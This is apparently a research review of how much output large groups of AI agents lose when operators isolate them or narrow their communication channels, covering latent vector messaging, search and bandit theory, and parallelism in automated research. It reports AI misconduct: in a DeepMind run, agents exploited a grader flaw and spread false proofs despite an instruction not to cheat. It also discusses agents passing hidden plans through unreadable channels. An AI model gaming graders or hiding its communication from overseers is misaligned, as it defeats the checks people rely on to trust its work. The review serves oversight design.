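Agents can save some tokens without exchanging vectors. In the HyLaT tests, text agents without special training used 1,248 tokens per question, while those trained to write more briefly used 505. The trained text agents were also more accurate, although their training included questions of the same kinds. Training achieved much of the saving, but these agents still used about seven times as many tokens as HyLaT, which needed 72.

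#### From exam questions to a browser

LatentMAS agents also reason in vectors before they pass anything on, while the text agents write out their reasoning, often over thousands of tokens. On one mathematics exam with the 8-billion-parameter model, the text group took 2,808 seconds, LatentMAS 688 and a single agent 421. Much of the fourfold speed-up therefore comes from not writing out the reasoning. A company could forbid vectors in messages and still let each agent reason in them privately, but nobody has measured how much would be lost under that narrower rule.

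It might be fairly cheap on a long job, where agents spend most of their time on other work. In the two-agent programming tests by Khatua and colleagues, agents used up to 20% of their steps on messages. If latent communication made those steps free and changed nothing else, the agents would finish at most

1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 times as fast

Agents with free messages might also share more and duplicate less work, which this calculation leaves out.

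There are no published results for any of the four systems with frontier models or on jobs that last hours or days. Most of the tests used exam questions or short programming problems. Fu and colleagues did test some texts of more than 8,000 tokens, and the cache scored 30.7% against 25.6% for text, but the models had only about half a billion parameters. They also found smaller relative gains when the receiving model was larger. Outside researchers can't run such tests on closed models because they have no access to the internal vectors.

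Most of this research also arranges agents in a fixed order, unlike an AI workforce. *Cache Merging as a Convergent Replicated State for Multi-Agent Latent Reasoning* (2026) points out that LatentMAS and RecursiveMAS connect agents in sequence, so the result depends on their order. It proposes a way to merge caches that removes duplicates and gives the same result in any order, which 1,000 agents working at once would need. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (October 2026) still uses four copies of one model in sequence.

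### The numbers in AI 2027

The best-known figures for a related choice, whether a model reasons in vectors or in English, come from a story. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a company called OpenBrain whose model, Agent-4, thinks and remembers in "neuralese", an informal name for reasoning in vectors. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain comes to distrust Agent-4 and locks the memory bank that its copies share, so half a million copies have to message each other in English. The company later builds Safer-1, a model that reasons in English. Agent-4 had made AI research go 70 times as fast as it would without AI, and Safer-1 makes it go 20 times as fast.

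Going from 70 to 20 is a loss of 71%, far more than in any of the tests above. But these figures are guesses, and the scenario's introduction says that "much of this is guesswork". The lower figure is also for the new model. The story gives no figure for how much the lock slowed Agent-4, although the lock is much closer to the rule an operator would impose on an AI workforce.

Safer-1 differs from Agent-4 in several ways besides its language. OpenBrain starts from the initial training of an older model, Agent-2, and removes the vector-based memory. It adds programs that reword the model's reasoning to disrupt hidden messages. For large tasks, separate copies of the model make the plan, explain it and carry it out. Any of these changes could slow research, and AI 2027 doesn't estimate how much of the slowdown comes from each.

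In the story, the loss is also temporary. By January 2028, a successor called Safer-2, whose reasoning is still readable, roughly matches Agent-4 as it was in October 2027. But OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power has also risen from 20% to 50%, so even in the story, the recovery doesn't show that AIs can keep their reasoning readable with little loss of capability.

### An agreement to do without it

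Some people want AI companies to agree not to use latent communication. In *Features that current AIs don't have that future AIs will have*, an online discussion, one participant objects to treating neuralese as inevitable, thinks it reasonable for the companies to coordinate on a ban, and wants their employees to publicly refuse to work on neuralese. If every company used only text, none would fall behind the others by doing so, and all would keep a record that people could read. An agreement would be easier to reach before companies had built their systems around vectors.

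The safety argument for allowing only text is that agents could otherwise pass things to each other unseen. *Persistent Latent Misalignment, a new dimension of misalignment?*, a forum post about LatentMAS, warns that one agent's plan to act against people could reach the next agent without ever appearing in words. Such thoughts might grow worse or fade as agents pass them on. The author is unsure which would happen and knows of no long-term studies. Fu and colleagues list communication without text as a possible benefit, since models could work together without exposing private text.

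The savings are also a reason to break such an agreement. According to the forum post, frontier companies will almost certainly adopt the technique, whatever the safety implications, if its gains are as large as the paper claims. The savings in time give a company more reason to defect than the small gains in accuracy, which give it little, especially for work in which agents mostly reason and pass on their conclusions.

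Another participant in the online discussion doubts that companies would keep refusing to use vectors as the evidence for them improves. This participant expects companies to build models that translate neuralese into words, admit that the translation guarantees nothing, and argue that reading an agent's written reasoning guarantees nothing either. LatentMAS already has a "debug mode" that converts its vectors to text. But a partly readable channel may not satisfy an overseer. In HyLaT's messages, for example, the text states the agent's answer while the vectors carry its reasons.

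An agreement would also have to allow ordinary uses of the cache. Companies can save time by reusing the cache of a text that several agents need to read, and this hides nothing if they keep the text. A ban could permit those caches and forbid any that contain latent steps. An inspector could recompute a sample of caches from the logged text and compare them with the ones the agents received, since a cache with latent steps would not match. The inspector would need access to the company's model and logs.

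## How the loss grows with the number of agents

If two agents lose 10% of their output when an operator isolates them, 10,000 agents might also lose 10%, or they might lose nearly everything. Experiments don't yet show which. Anthropic's search for software flaws used 45 agents with a forum but never varied the number. Khatua and colleagues went from two agents to four, but every group could send messages, so there was no isolated group for comparison. Mathematicians have studied much larger groups, though only on simplified problems. For 10,000 agents, their results range from no loss to about 99%. The size of the loss depends largely on whether a single agent can recognise the answer when it finds it.

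### Comparing options

Suppose the company wants the fastest settings for the browser's cache, which keeps copies of pages the browser has already fetched. An agent can test a combination of settings by loading a page and timing it. Loading times vary, so an agent needs many tests to tell a good combination from a slightly better one.

Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem. *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hillel, Koren and colleagues, 2013) studies it with k players who work in parallel to find the best option, or one close to it, with as few tests each as possible. Players who never communicate finish no sooner than one player would, because each has to find the best option for itself. Players who communicate once, at the end, can finish about √k times as fast as one player. If they exchange information a modest number of times along the way, they can finish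 k times as fast.

For 10,000 agents, the speed-ups are therefore

one exchange at the end: √10,000 = 100

several exchanges: 10,000

The figure of 100 applies to independent agents, because an operator normally collects their results when they finish. Stopping them from communicating before then would make the job take 100 times as long, a 99% loss of speed.

To get the factor of 100, each agent takes a random 6% of the options. It spends half its time finding the best of those and the other half retesting it. It then reports which option it chose and the average result. Few agents choose the best option overall, but on average at least 200 of the 10,000 do, and their combined tests are enough to identify it. The guarantee requires at least 100 options and, like the other bandit results here, ignores logarithmic factors, so these speed-ups are only approximate.

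Hillel and colleagues prove that no method with a single exchange can do much better in general. In their hardest case, two options are almost equally good and all the others are useless. Say there are a million options, and separating the best two takes about a million tests. Agents that share results can find the two good options together and divide the tests between them, so each needs on the order of 100. Agents that can't share have to find the good options separately. An agent with time for t tests has about a t in 1,000,000 chance of coming across the best option, and then has at most t tests to spend on it. Together, the 10,000 agents give that option about

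10,000 × (t / 1,000,000) × t = t² / 100

tests. For this to reach a million, t has to be 10,000, which is 100 times as many tests per agent. About 99% of the agents never come across the best option, and nobody can tell them where it is.

Tao, Zhang and Zhou (2019), in *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction*, worked out what happens between these extremes, when agents know in advance how long they have. With K agents, the speed-up is roughly

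K^((R − 1)/R)

where R is one more than the number of exchanges. The table applies this to 10,000 agents.

| Exchanges | Approximate speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 464 |
| 3 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 3,600 |

Agents can do better if they accept an option slightly worse than the best. In the scheme by Hillel and colleagues, the agents repeatedly test all the remaining options equally, pool the results and discard the worst, using a stricter cut-off each time. If results are on a scale from 0 to 1 and the agents want to come within 0.01 of the best, eight exchanges are enough for the full factor of 10,000.

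### Searching for one thing

Searching for a web page that crashes the browser is different because an agent can tell immediately when it has found one, and one is enough to finish the job.

Fraigniaud, Korman and Rodeh (2015), in *Parallel Exhaustive Search without Coordination*, imagined a long row of boxes, one of which contains a treasure. Finding it matters more if it is near the start, so one searcher working alone would open the boxes in order. Searchers who can't coordinate choose at random, but from a gradually widening range. With 10,000 searchers, each opens two of the first 10,001 boxes, then two more from the first 20,002, and so on. Their speed-up is

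(k/4)(1 + 1/k)²

which is about 2,500 for 10,000 searchers, compared with 10,000 if they coordinated perfectly. Fraigniaud and colleagues prove that no uncoordinated method can do better. The loss is 44% with two searchers and 70% with ten, and then levels off at 75%, however many more join.

The loss is smaller still if the treasure is equally likely to be in any box. Korman and Rodeh (2017), in *Parallel Search with no Coordination*, found that uncoordinated searchers take about twice as long as coordinated ones in this case. Suppose 10,000 agents are looking for the one page out of a million that crashes the browser. On average, they find it after checking about 50 pages each if they divide the pages among themselves, and about 100 each if every agent checks the pages in its own random order.

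An operator could remove even this loss without opening a message channel, by numbering the agents and giving each its own list of pages. But if an agent fails, its pages go unchecked. Fraigniaud and colleagues recommend uncoordinated search mainly because it keeps working when searchers crash. An operator who monitors the agents, however, could reassign a failed agent's list.

Searchers do need some information before they set out. Feinerman, Korman and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Search on the Plane without Communication*, studied a problem modelled on ants looking for food around a nest. The searchers start together on a grid, and the food is an unknown distance D away. Even perfectly coordinated searchers need time of at least about

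D + D²/k

because someone has to walk to the food, and the group has to cover the area in between. Searchers who can't communicate take only a constant factor longer if they know roughly how many of them there are. A large group can afford to spread out quickly, while a small one has to search close to the nest first. If they have no idea of their number, the time increases by a factor that grows slightly faster than log k.

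That knowledge takes up very little space. Feinerman and Korman (2017) proved in *The ANTS Problem* that log log k bits, give or take a constant, are both necessary and sufficient. The searchers only need to know k to within a factor of two, so they can be given just the exponent of the nearest power of two. For 10,000 searchers, that power is 2^13, and the exponent 13 fits in four bits.

The formula also shows a limit that communication can't remove. If the food is 1,000 steps away, 1,000 searchers need about 2,000 steps and 10,000 searchers need about 1,100, because each still has to walk the distance. A browser job also has parts that more agents can't speed up, such as a test that takes an hour to run.

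So 10,000 agents that can't communicate lose almost all their speed when comparing cache settings, but at most three quarters of it when looking for a crash. An agent that finds a crash doesn't need results from the others. But a single page-load time means little until it is combined with many more, and agents that can't pool their timings don't know which settings to test further. Fraigniaud and colleagues note that search is unusual in this respect, since most problems can't be parallelised efficiently without coordination.

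### Copies that make the same choice

The results on uncoordinated search assume that each searcher makes its random choices independently. If 10,000 searchers all opened the same boxes in the same order, they would be no faster than one searcher. Copies of a language model fall somewhere between these two cases.

In the experiment where 18 of 30 agents gave their code branch the same name, they chose "mvp-game-loop". A name clash is easy to fix, but Anthropic also saw agents make the same choices in the work itself. When agents had to write short stories with no guidance on the subject, several in different runs called their first one "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does it, the agents chose the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same moment.

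An invented example shows how this would affect the loss. Suppose a browser has 10,000 possible flaws to investigate, and each agent picks one without knowing the others' choices. The table shows how much of the agents' effort duplicates another agent's, first if all choose at random, then if 60% pick the same flaw and the rest choose at random.

| Agents | Duplicated if all choose at random | Duplicated if 60% choose alike |
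|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 67% |

If agents choose flaws at random, duplication is negligible in a small group and serious in a large one, but if they tend to choose the same flaws, it is serious even in a small group and grows more slowly as agents are added. The table overstates the waste if a second agent sometimes finds what the first missed. An operator with a list of the flaws could avoid most of the duplication by assigning them to different agents.

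Letting agents communicate doesn't necessarily stop them from duplicating each other's work. Anthropic asked a group of agents that could talk to each other to work together and each build something impressive. More than half built either ray tracers (programs that draw realistic images by following rays of light) or compilers that can compile themselves, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. Some of the duplication among isolated agents would therefore remain even if they could communicate, and that part shouldn't count as a loss from isolating them.

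Similar agents can also overload whatever they share. In the job-queue experiment, each agent checked the queue 30 times a second, and the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. If 10,000 agents checked at the same rate, they would send 300,000 requests a second to a system that could handle no more work than before.

Conflicts between tasks could grow faster than the number of agents. The three agents that fought over one server formed three pairs, but 10,000 agents form about 50 million. If one pair in a million had incompatible tasks, a company with 100 agents would probably see no conflicts, and one with 10,000 would see about 50. A planner that tracked the assignments could prevent many of these conflicts, although it would have to notice that two tasks were incompatible even though each looked reasonable.

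Anthropic's only data on larger groups come from the game-building experiment. As the groups grew from 10 agents to 80, the share of proposed changes that the agents merged fell, steeply for the two oldest models. Larger groups were harder to coordinate even with a forum, but the experiment had no groups without one for comparison. Anthropic also expects agents in real use to behave less alike than these did, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models. A company that runs 10,000 copies of one model on one browser would get less of that variety.

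### When each agent has part of the information

In a large job, no agent can read everything. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) works out how many messages agents need when an operator divides a long input equally among them. The agents are idealised Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The paper measures time as the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another.

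Here N is the length of the input, w is the number of agents, and k is the number of facts an agent must chain together. All entries omit constant factors.

| Task | Example | Time | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Find the one rule about a given font | Constant | Constant |
| State tracking | Work out how a page looks after a long series of edits | N/w + log w | w |
| Multi-step reasoning | Find who wrote the function that the failing test calls | k | k |

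Recall takes few messages. Every agent checks its own part of the input, and the one that finds the rule reports it. Adding agents lets the group cover a longer input without sending more messages.

State tracking benefits most from having many agents. Each agent works out the combined effect of the edits in its own part. The agents then combine their results in pairs, repeatedly, until one agent has the answer. With a million edits, 1,000 agents need about 1,010 steps, 10,000 need about 113 and 100,000 need about 27. The number of messages rises in proportion to the number of agents, so going from 10,000 to 100,000 agents takes ten times as many messages but makes the group only about four times as fast. For many tasks of this kind, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that no method can reduce the number of messages by more than a constant factor. An operator who capped the total number of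 messages would therefore also limit how many agents could usefully share the work.

Multi-step reasoning needs messages but gets no faster with more agents. Suppose one agent knows which function a failing test calls, and another knows who wrote that function. The second can't answer until the first has reported, so the group needs about one message for each step. The number of messages is the same for ten agents as for 10,000, but the total computation grows because each agent has to check at every step whether it has the next fact. A broadcast counts as one message here, however many agents have to read it.

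Extra independent agents can't always replace messages. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues considered agents that each read a whole string of ones and zeros, reason briefly and vote on whether the number of ones is odd or even. For voting to work, the number of agents has to grow faster than any fixed power of the string's length. If the agents can combine their results, one agent per digit is enough for the same amount of reasoning time. A single agent can also solve the problem by working through every digit in turn, so this task can still be done without messages, but it takes longer.

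The researchers tested these predictions with two of Meta's Llama models, giving the agents fixed instructions about who should send what to whom. On the odd-or-even problem, the larger model was consistently more accurate when agents combined results in pairs than when they voted, especially on long strings. On questions about chains of facts, messages generally helped more as the chains got longer. For chains of four, voting sometimes did better, perhaps because each round of messages was another chance to make a mistake. These puzzles have a known way to divide the work, but a company building a browser would have to find one for itself.

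### Duplication in models of research

Economists who study automated research usually represent duplication with a single number. A common version of their model, which goes back to the economist Charles Jones, is

rate of progress = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers and A is the current level of technology. In AI research, A often means how efficiently algorithms use compute. The number β represents how much harder new ideas become to find as technology improves. The number λ represents how well researchers can work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, some of their work overlaps or gets in the way of other work. Compared with one researcher, 10,000 would make progress faster by a factor of

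λ = 0.7: 10,000^0.7 ≈ 631

λ = 0.5: 10,000^0.5 = 100

The bandit result has the same form. When agents compare options, λ is 1 if they share freely and 0.5 if they communicate only once, at the end. When agents search for a treasure without coordinating, λ stays at 1 and they lose only a constant factor. So isolation can lower λ a great deal or not at all, even in problems simple enough to solve exactly.

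Forecasters disagree widely about the value of λ for research. The online post *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* compares values of 0.7 and 0.1 in Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how quickly AI could take over human work. With a λ of 0.1, 10,000 researchers would make progress only 2.5 times as fast as one. The lower value delayed full automation by five years under the model's best-guess assumptions and by two under its aggressive ones.

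In another online discussion, one participant gave 0.4 as a median estimate and said there was little evidence either way. Someone else found this implausible, because it would mean that 1,000 average researchers at OpenAI achieve no more than one average researcher working 16 times as fast. That person thought the true value was probably higher, but didn't rule out 0.4.

Two of the most recent models don't choose a value. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid assuming that λ and β are constant, and estimate only their combined effect. If λ and β are constant and growth is steady, that combined effect is

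λ/β = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort

λ can't be determined from this ratio alone. Suppose efficiency and research effort both tripled every year. Then λ and β would have to be equal, but they could both be 0.7 or both be 0.5. With all else equal, 10,000 researchers would make progress 631 times as fast as one researcher if λ were 0.7, and 100 times as fast if it were 0.5.

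Such estimates are based on evidence from human research. Cunningham and colleagues use past data on human researchers to predict the effect of automated ones. They found no public data on the share of companies' research budgets spent on running AI models as researchers. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a forum post, argues that work on this question so far has relied on flawed data and models. Nobody has measured λ for a large AI workforce, or how isolation would change it.

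Human researchers read each other's papers and talk to each other, so a λ based on their work already includes the benefits of communication, and isolated AI agents could have a lower one. Even for AI agents that communicate, λ could be higher or lower than for people. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) notes that AI researchers can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. He thinks this might greatly increase how many can work together usefully. But he also notes that copies of a model have very similar biases, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did together. Isolating the agents would remove much of the advantage of sharing but leave their similar biases.

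Suppose, purely as an illustration, that isolation lowered λ from 0.7 to 0.5. The output lost would then be

1 − L^0.5 / L^0.7 = 1 − L^(−0.2)

which grows with the number of agents. The table compares this with the results for search and for choosing between options.

| Agents | Search without coordination | Choosing options with one exchange at the end | Research, if λ falls from 0.7 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
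| 10 | 70% | Too few for the result to apply | 37% |
| 100 | 74% | 90% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 97% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 75% | 99% | 84% |

Trammell doubts that any fixed λ can describe very large groups, because a fixed λ implies that a company could make progress as fast as it liked by adding enough researchers. He proposes instead that a field can use only so many researchers at any given time, and that more of them add nothing until someone finds a better way to divide, coordinate and combine their work. Experiments also contain steps that have to wait for earlier ones, and adding agents can't shorten those steps.

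The loss from isolation would grow differently if there were a ceiling on how many agents a problem could usefully occupy. Suppose a research problem could occupy 2,000 agents that communicate but only 500 that don't. A company with 400 agents would lose nothing by isolating them. One with 2,000 would lose 75%, and so would one with 10,000, because agents beyond the first 2,000 would add nothing even if they could communicate. A company could therefore test a few hundred agents, find no loss, and wrongly conclude that it could isolate its full workforce without loss.

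Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents a well-defined research problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and measuring how much progress they make in a fixed time. If researchers ran each group with and without messages, they could also see how isolation changes λ, or where the ceiling is. Groups of two to four agents are too small for this. In the illustration above, two isolated agents would lose 13% and four would lose 24%. When Kim and colleagues tested groups of three, each score had a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so a loss growing this way would be very hard to distinguish from one that stays the same.

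## How much usefulness survives when channels are narrowed

An operator who worries about what agents send each other can narrow the channels between them without closing them. Each agent could write to only one other agent, send messages of at most 100 tokens, or receive messages from the others once an hour. If a narrowed channel keeps most of the usefulness of an open one, Drexler's low estimate of how much usefulness is lost can hold even on jobs where full isolation would lose a lot.

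Besides the output lost, it helps to know how much of the benefit of communicating a narrow channel keeps:

share of benefit kept = (narrow − none) / (open − none)

Each word stands for the output with that kind of channel. Suppose the browser agents finish 400 tasks with open channels, 300 with none and 380 with short messages. Short messages keep 80 of the 100 tasks that open channels add, or 80% of the benefit of communicating, and the company's output is 5% lower than with open channels.

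### Fewer links between agents

In *TodyComm*, Fan, Tognoli and colleagues (2026) limited how many other agents each agent could hear from. Six agents running GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, answered exam questions over four rounds. They worked alone in the first round. Before each later round, a controller selected which agents would see which others' answers and reasoning. It gave each agent a score between 0 and 1, based on what that agent and its neighbours had written so far, and left out agents with low scores. It then linked pairs of the remaining agents in order of the product of their scores, skipping any link that would form a loop. The controller learned by trial and error, from whether the group's final answer was right.

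Without a cap, six agents can have up to 15 links in a round. If each may send to only one other agent and receive from only one, they can have at most five.

Fan and colleagues compared a cap of one or two links with no cap in 24 cases. With a cap, accuracy rose in 15 cases, fell in eight and stayed the same in one. The changes ranged from −2.2 to +5.9 percentage points. Token use fell in 23 cases, usually by less than 5%, but by about a quarter on one set of questions.

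Between two and four of the six agents turned against the group partway through and argued for a particular wrong answer. A cap on links helps in that situation because it keeps bad advice out, which is why the cap appears to do no harm to accuracy here. The table averages the published changes in accuracy over the four sets of questions.

| Adversarial agents, out of six | Change with one link (points) | Change with two links (points) |
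|---|---|---|
| Two | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Three | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Four | +2.5 | +1.4 |

Almost all the improvement came from groups with four adversaries. Each honest agent in those groups had only one honest colleague, so a second link could only lead to an adversary. With two or three adversaries, the caps made almost no difference on average.

A cap also couldn't do much harm here, because the agents all saw the same question and gained little from each other's messages. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, one agent working alone scored 70.6%. Six agents with two adversaries and no cap scored 72.1%. With four adversaries and one link each, the group scored 70.6%, the same as the single agent. Fan and colleagues leave purely cooperative groups to future work.

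Even in the groups with no cap, the controller avoided unreliable agents. When every agent instead read every other, accuracy on MMLU with two adversaries was 64.9%, and the agents used nearly twice as many tokens. Fan and colleagues also ran a group of 20 in which 12 agents turned adversarial and each agent could have at most five links. It scored 68.6%, within the range of the small groups with a similar share of adversaries, and used only slightly more tokens per agent. They didn't report results for a group of 20 without a cap.

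### Shorter messages

A limit on message length matters more when agents hold different information, and so does the content of the messages. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) begins with two agents checking an order. One knows which connector the customer ordered, and the other knows which one arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent can report only a 50% chance that the order is right. They learn nothing by exchanging those estimates, but they can determine whether the order is right if they exchange the connector types.

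They measure the loss as

information lost = uncertainty after reading the reports − uncertainty after reading the evidence

For the connectors, this is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is all the missing information. In a fuller version with capacity and temperature limits, pooled estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while sending the specifications within a 64-token limit gave it in all 60.

Sharing only estimates is sometimes enough. In another task, three agents each read a separate, unreliable sensor on a machine that might be faulty. A formula that combined their estimates, and corrected for evidence they had in common, recovered the exact probability in all 32 cases. It worked because the sensors' errors were independent for a machine in a given condition. The order check is different because neither connector type is informative without the other. An operator who let browser agents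 report only a confidence score might therefore lose nothing when the agents vote on whether a test is unreliable, but lose a great deal when they need to fit two components together.

#### Asking before sending

A sender may also not know what the receiver needs. Chu and Shen gave one agent a table of 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries and told another which entry it had to look up. With 64 tokens and a plain labelled format, the table holder could send about seven entries. If m of K entries arrive and the receiver guesses whenever the one it needs is missing, then

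accuracy = m/K + ½(1 − m/K) = ½ + m/(2K)

With seven entries, the formula predicts 72% for the small table and 55% for the large one. Usefulness rises in a straight line as the channel widens, so a short message never captures most of the value. The actual score over both sizes was 74 out of 100, somewhat better than predicted. Exactly half the entries in each table were "yes", so the entries that arrived gave some information about the others.

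When the receiver asked for its entry first, it answered all 100 questions correctly within the same 64 tokens. In theory, a question and reply for a table of 1,024 entries needs only

log₂ 1,024 + 1 = 11 bits

while a sender that doesn't know the question needs a number of bits proportional to the size of the table.

Better encoding can make the question unnecessary. Chu and Shen rewrote the table in hexadecimal, which packs four entries into one character. This reduced a 64-entry table from 460 tokens to about 30, so the sender could include the whole table. Both methods then answered all 50 sampled questions correctly. Hexadecimal is a poor choice for an operator who wants people to read the messages, unless software decodes it.

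Very compact messages can also be hard for agents to use. With 1,024 entries, the whole table fitted into about 240 tokens, but the receiver answered 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 when the researchers allowed it eight times as many tokens for reasoning. Asking first used only 28 tokens of messages and also gave 25 correct answers, but the agents used about eight times as many tokens in total as with the complete table. A company could meet a limit on messages this way but use more compute.

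Agents don't always ask, either. Gemma, a small Google model, left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges, and asking first did slightly worse than sending whatever fitted. Dividing a limit badly can also lower accuracy. In the order check, agents that took turns had to split the 64 tokens, and the instructions limited the first agent to two facts, although its three relevant facts would have fitted. Groups running the larger Qwen model got 53 of 60 answers right this way, compared with all 60 when each agent chose its facts separately.

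#### Messages about the next step

The tasks in those tests are artificial, and the facts fit easily into short records. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* tested short messages on more practical work. A sender saw the wider context of a job, such as the state of a code repository and earlier failures, and wrote a message to a receiver that saw only its own part. Messages were limited to 128 tokens by default. The receiver chose its next step, which counted as correct if both the object, such as a file, and the action were right.

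The table shows how often the next step was correct. Qwen3.5-9B received messages from a larger Qwen model, and GPT-5.4 received them from another copy of itself.

| Task and receiver | No message | Short message | Sender's whole context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding relevant code (ContextBench), Qwen | 63.3% | 77.5% | 29.4% |
| Finding relevant code, GPT-5.4 | 60.0% | 85.3% | 77.7% |
| Using tools over several steps (ToolSandbox), Qwen | 88.9% | 65.3% | 90.3% |
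| Using tools over several steps, GPT-5.4 | 65.3% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Customer service (τ-bench), Qwen | 13.9% | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| Customer service, GPT-5.4 | 24.0% | 14.7% | 18.0% |

On ContextBench, a short message worked better than sending nothing or sending everything. The receiver lacked the code it needed, and the sender could point to that code without burying it in other material. On ToolSandbox, Qwen usually had enough information already, and it did worse with the message. GPT-5.4 gained 34 points with a short message on the same benchmark, so we can't tell from the task alone whether one will help.

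Some of Qwen's gain on ContextBench came from the larger model's ability. When the messages came from a copy of Qwen instead, its accuracy was 56.5%, lower than with no messages. The GPT-5.4 results are more encouraging for using many copies of one model, at least for finding code. But all these scores are for a single step, and a message that improves the next step could still lead an agent towards a bad design.

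The cap on message length may have been too tight. In an audit of 480 ContextBench steps, the 404 messages that reached the cap raised accuracy by 10.6 points, while the 76 that ended before it raised accuracy by 32.9 points. The two groups came from different steps, so the cap may not explain the difference.

Accuracy depended on the wording of messages as well as their length. When the researchers put the same information into a strict new format, accuracy fell by 13.5 points on the customer service tasks, 6 on ContextBench and 3.5 on ToolSandbox, and stayed the same on a fourth benchmark. A rule that agents must write in a rigid format, as some advocates of limits propose, could therefore reduce accuracy even if the format can hold every fact. Accuracy also varied widely among receivers, from 3.6% to 73.1% across eight models that read identical messages. The worst of them often identified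 the right file and then chose the wrong action.

An operator can also send fewer messages. One study used 300 ContextBench records to compare never sending, always sending, and using a selector that chose between no message, a short message and the whole context.

| Policy | Accuracy | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|
| Never send | 65.0% | 1,300 |
| Selector | 73.7% | 1,735 |
| Always send | 78.7% | 3,235 |

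The selector kept 63% of the benefit for 22% of the extra tokens. Compared with always sending, it lost 6% of the output, while sending nothing lost 17%. The selector chose among results the researchers had already stored, so this wasn't a live test. In a live test on 36 ToolSandbox steps, skipping messages raised accuracy from 80.6% to 100% and used less than a third of the tokens.

### Less frequent contact

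Limiting how often agents communicate might help them explore. David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated group problem-solving in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). Each agent copied a more successful neighbour if it had one, and otherwise tried small changes to its own solution. On hard problems, groups that spread solutions quickly did better at first but worse in the long run, because everyone soon settled on the same fairly good solution. Slower groups kept more variety and eventually found better solutions.

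Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and Lazer tested a related idea on people in *How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence* (2018). Groups of three looked for the shortest route through a set of cities. Some people saw the others' routes in every round, some only now and then, and some never. Constant contact raised the average quality of the routes but made people less likely to find the best one. With occasional contact, people kept a high average and still often found the best route. Letting people reload their own best earlier route had much the same effect as constant contact, which suggests that saved state can also reduce variety.

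Other human evidence points the opposite way. In 2012, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported that groups of 16 people did better when their network spread information quickly, even on a problem meant to favour slow networks.

Near-identical agents may not gain from being kept apart. Lazer and Friedman's simulated agents all followed the same rule but started from different random solutions. Copies of a language model often make the same first choice, so separating them could just produce the same layout algorithm many times. An operator would have to add variety, for instance by assigning different starting designs or using several models.

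*The Troy Moment* (2026) includes a small test of mixed teams. Teams of three agents shared a message board while working on seven real software bugs, but the researchers had altered the tests so that no correct repair could pass. Teams that combined OpenAI's Sol, Anthropic's Fable and Google's Gemini recognised the contradiction in 19 of 21 attempts, compared with 14 of 21 for teams of three Sol agents. The difference could be due to chance, or to the abilities of Fable or Gemini rather than the mix itself, since the comparison included no all-Fable or all-Gemini teams.

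Agents that communicate infrequently can also lose most of the benefit of communicating. When Mao and colleagues let agents post only finished work, a pair of agents lost its entire speed-up, even though the posts could be as long as before. In the bandit problem, a few exchanges are enough for the full speed-up only if the agents can accept an option slightly worse than the best.

### DeepMind's 100 agents

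The main evidence for leaving channels wide and recording what agents send through them is Google DeepMind's run with 100 mathematical agents, in which a way of fooling the grader spread through a shared library. The agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, each in its own isolated environment, and had to prove 71 conjectures in Lean, a language that lets software check a proof. They could also use a public board and direct messages, and were told not to cheat.

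The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the grader and saved a way to exploit it in its notes for future runs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, other agents came across the false proofs while browsing the library for good techniques, worked out the method and copied it into their own files. Some later shared it in direct messages.

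By the grader's count, output nearly doubled over the next 27 minutes, when it accepted false proofs for the other 34 problems:

before the exploit: 37 / 57 ≈ 0.65 problems a minute

after it: 34 / 27 ≈ 1.26 problems a minute

A company that judged the library by this count would have credited it with 34 worthless proofs and overestimated the loss from closing it.

According to Clark, nine agents used the exploit despite the instruction, five refused at first and then joined in, and 24 refused and objected. The other 62 never noticed and kept working on hard proofs while the problems disappeared. The rules encouraged cheating because each problem closed to everyone else once an agent submitted an accepted proof. One agent saw others go unpunished and concluded that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff".

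One objector audited the library and privately warned three colleagues. Another confirmed the flaw with a test file, declined to exploit it, posted a public warning, filed a report and quit.

According to The Next Web, the researchers favour auditable channels because closing the channels would have removed the audit and would not have prevented the cheating. The run supports the first of these claims. Agents recognised the fraud because they could read each other's proofs, and the researchers could later reconstruct who had done what. Neither would have been possible if the agents had used a hidden channel.

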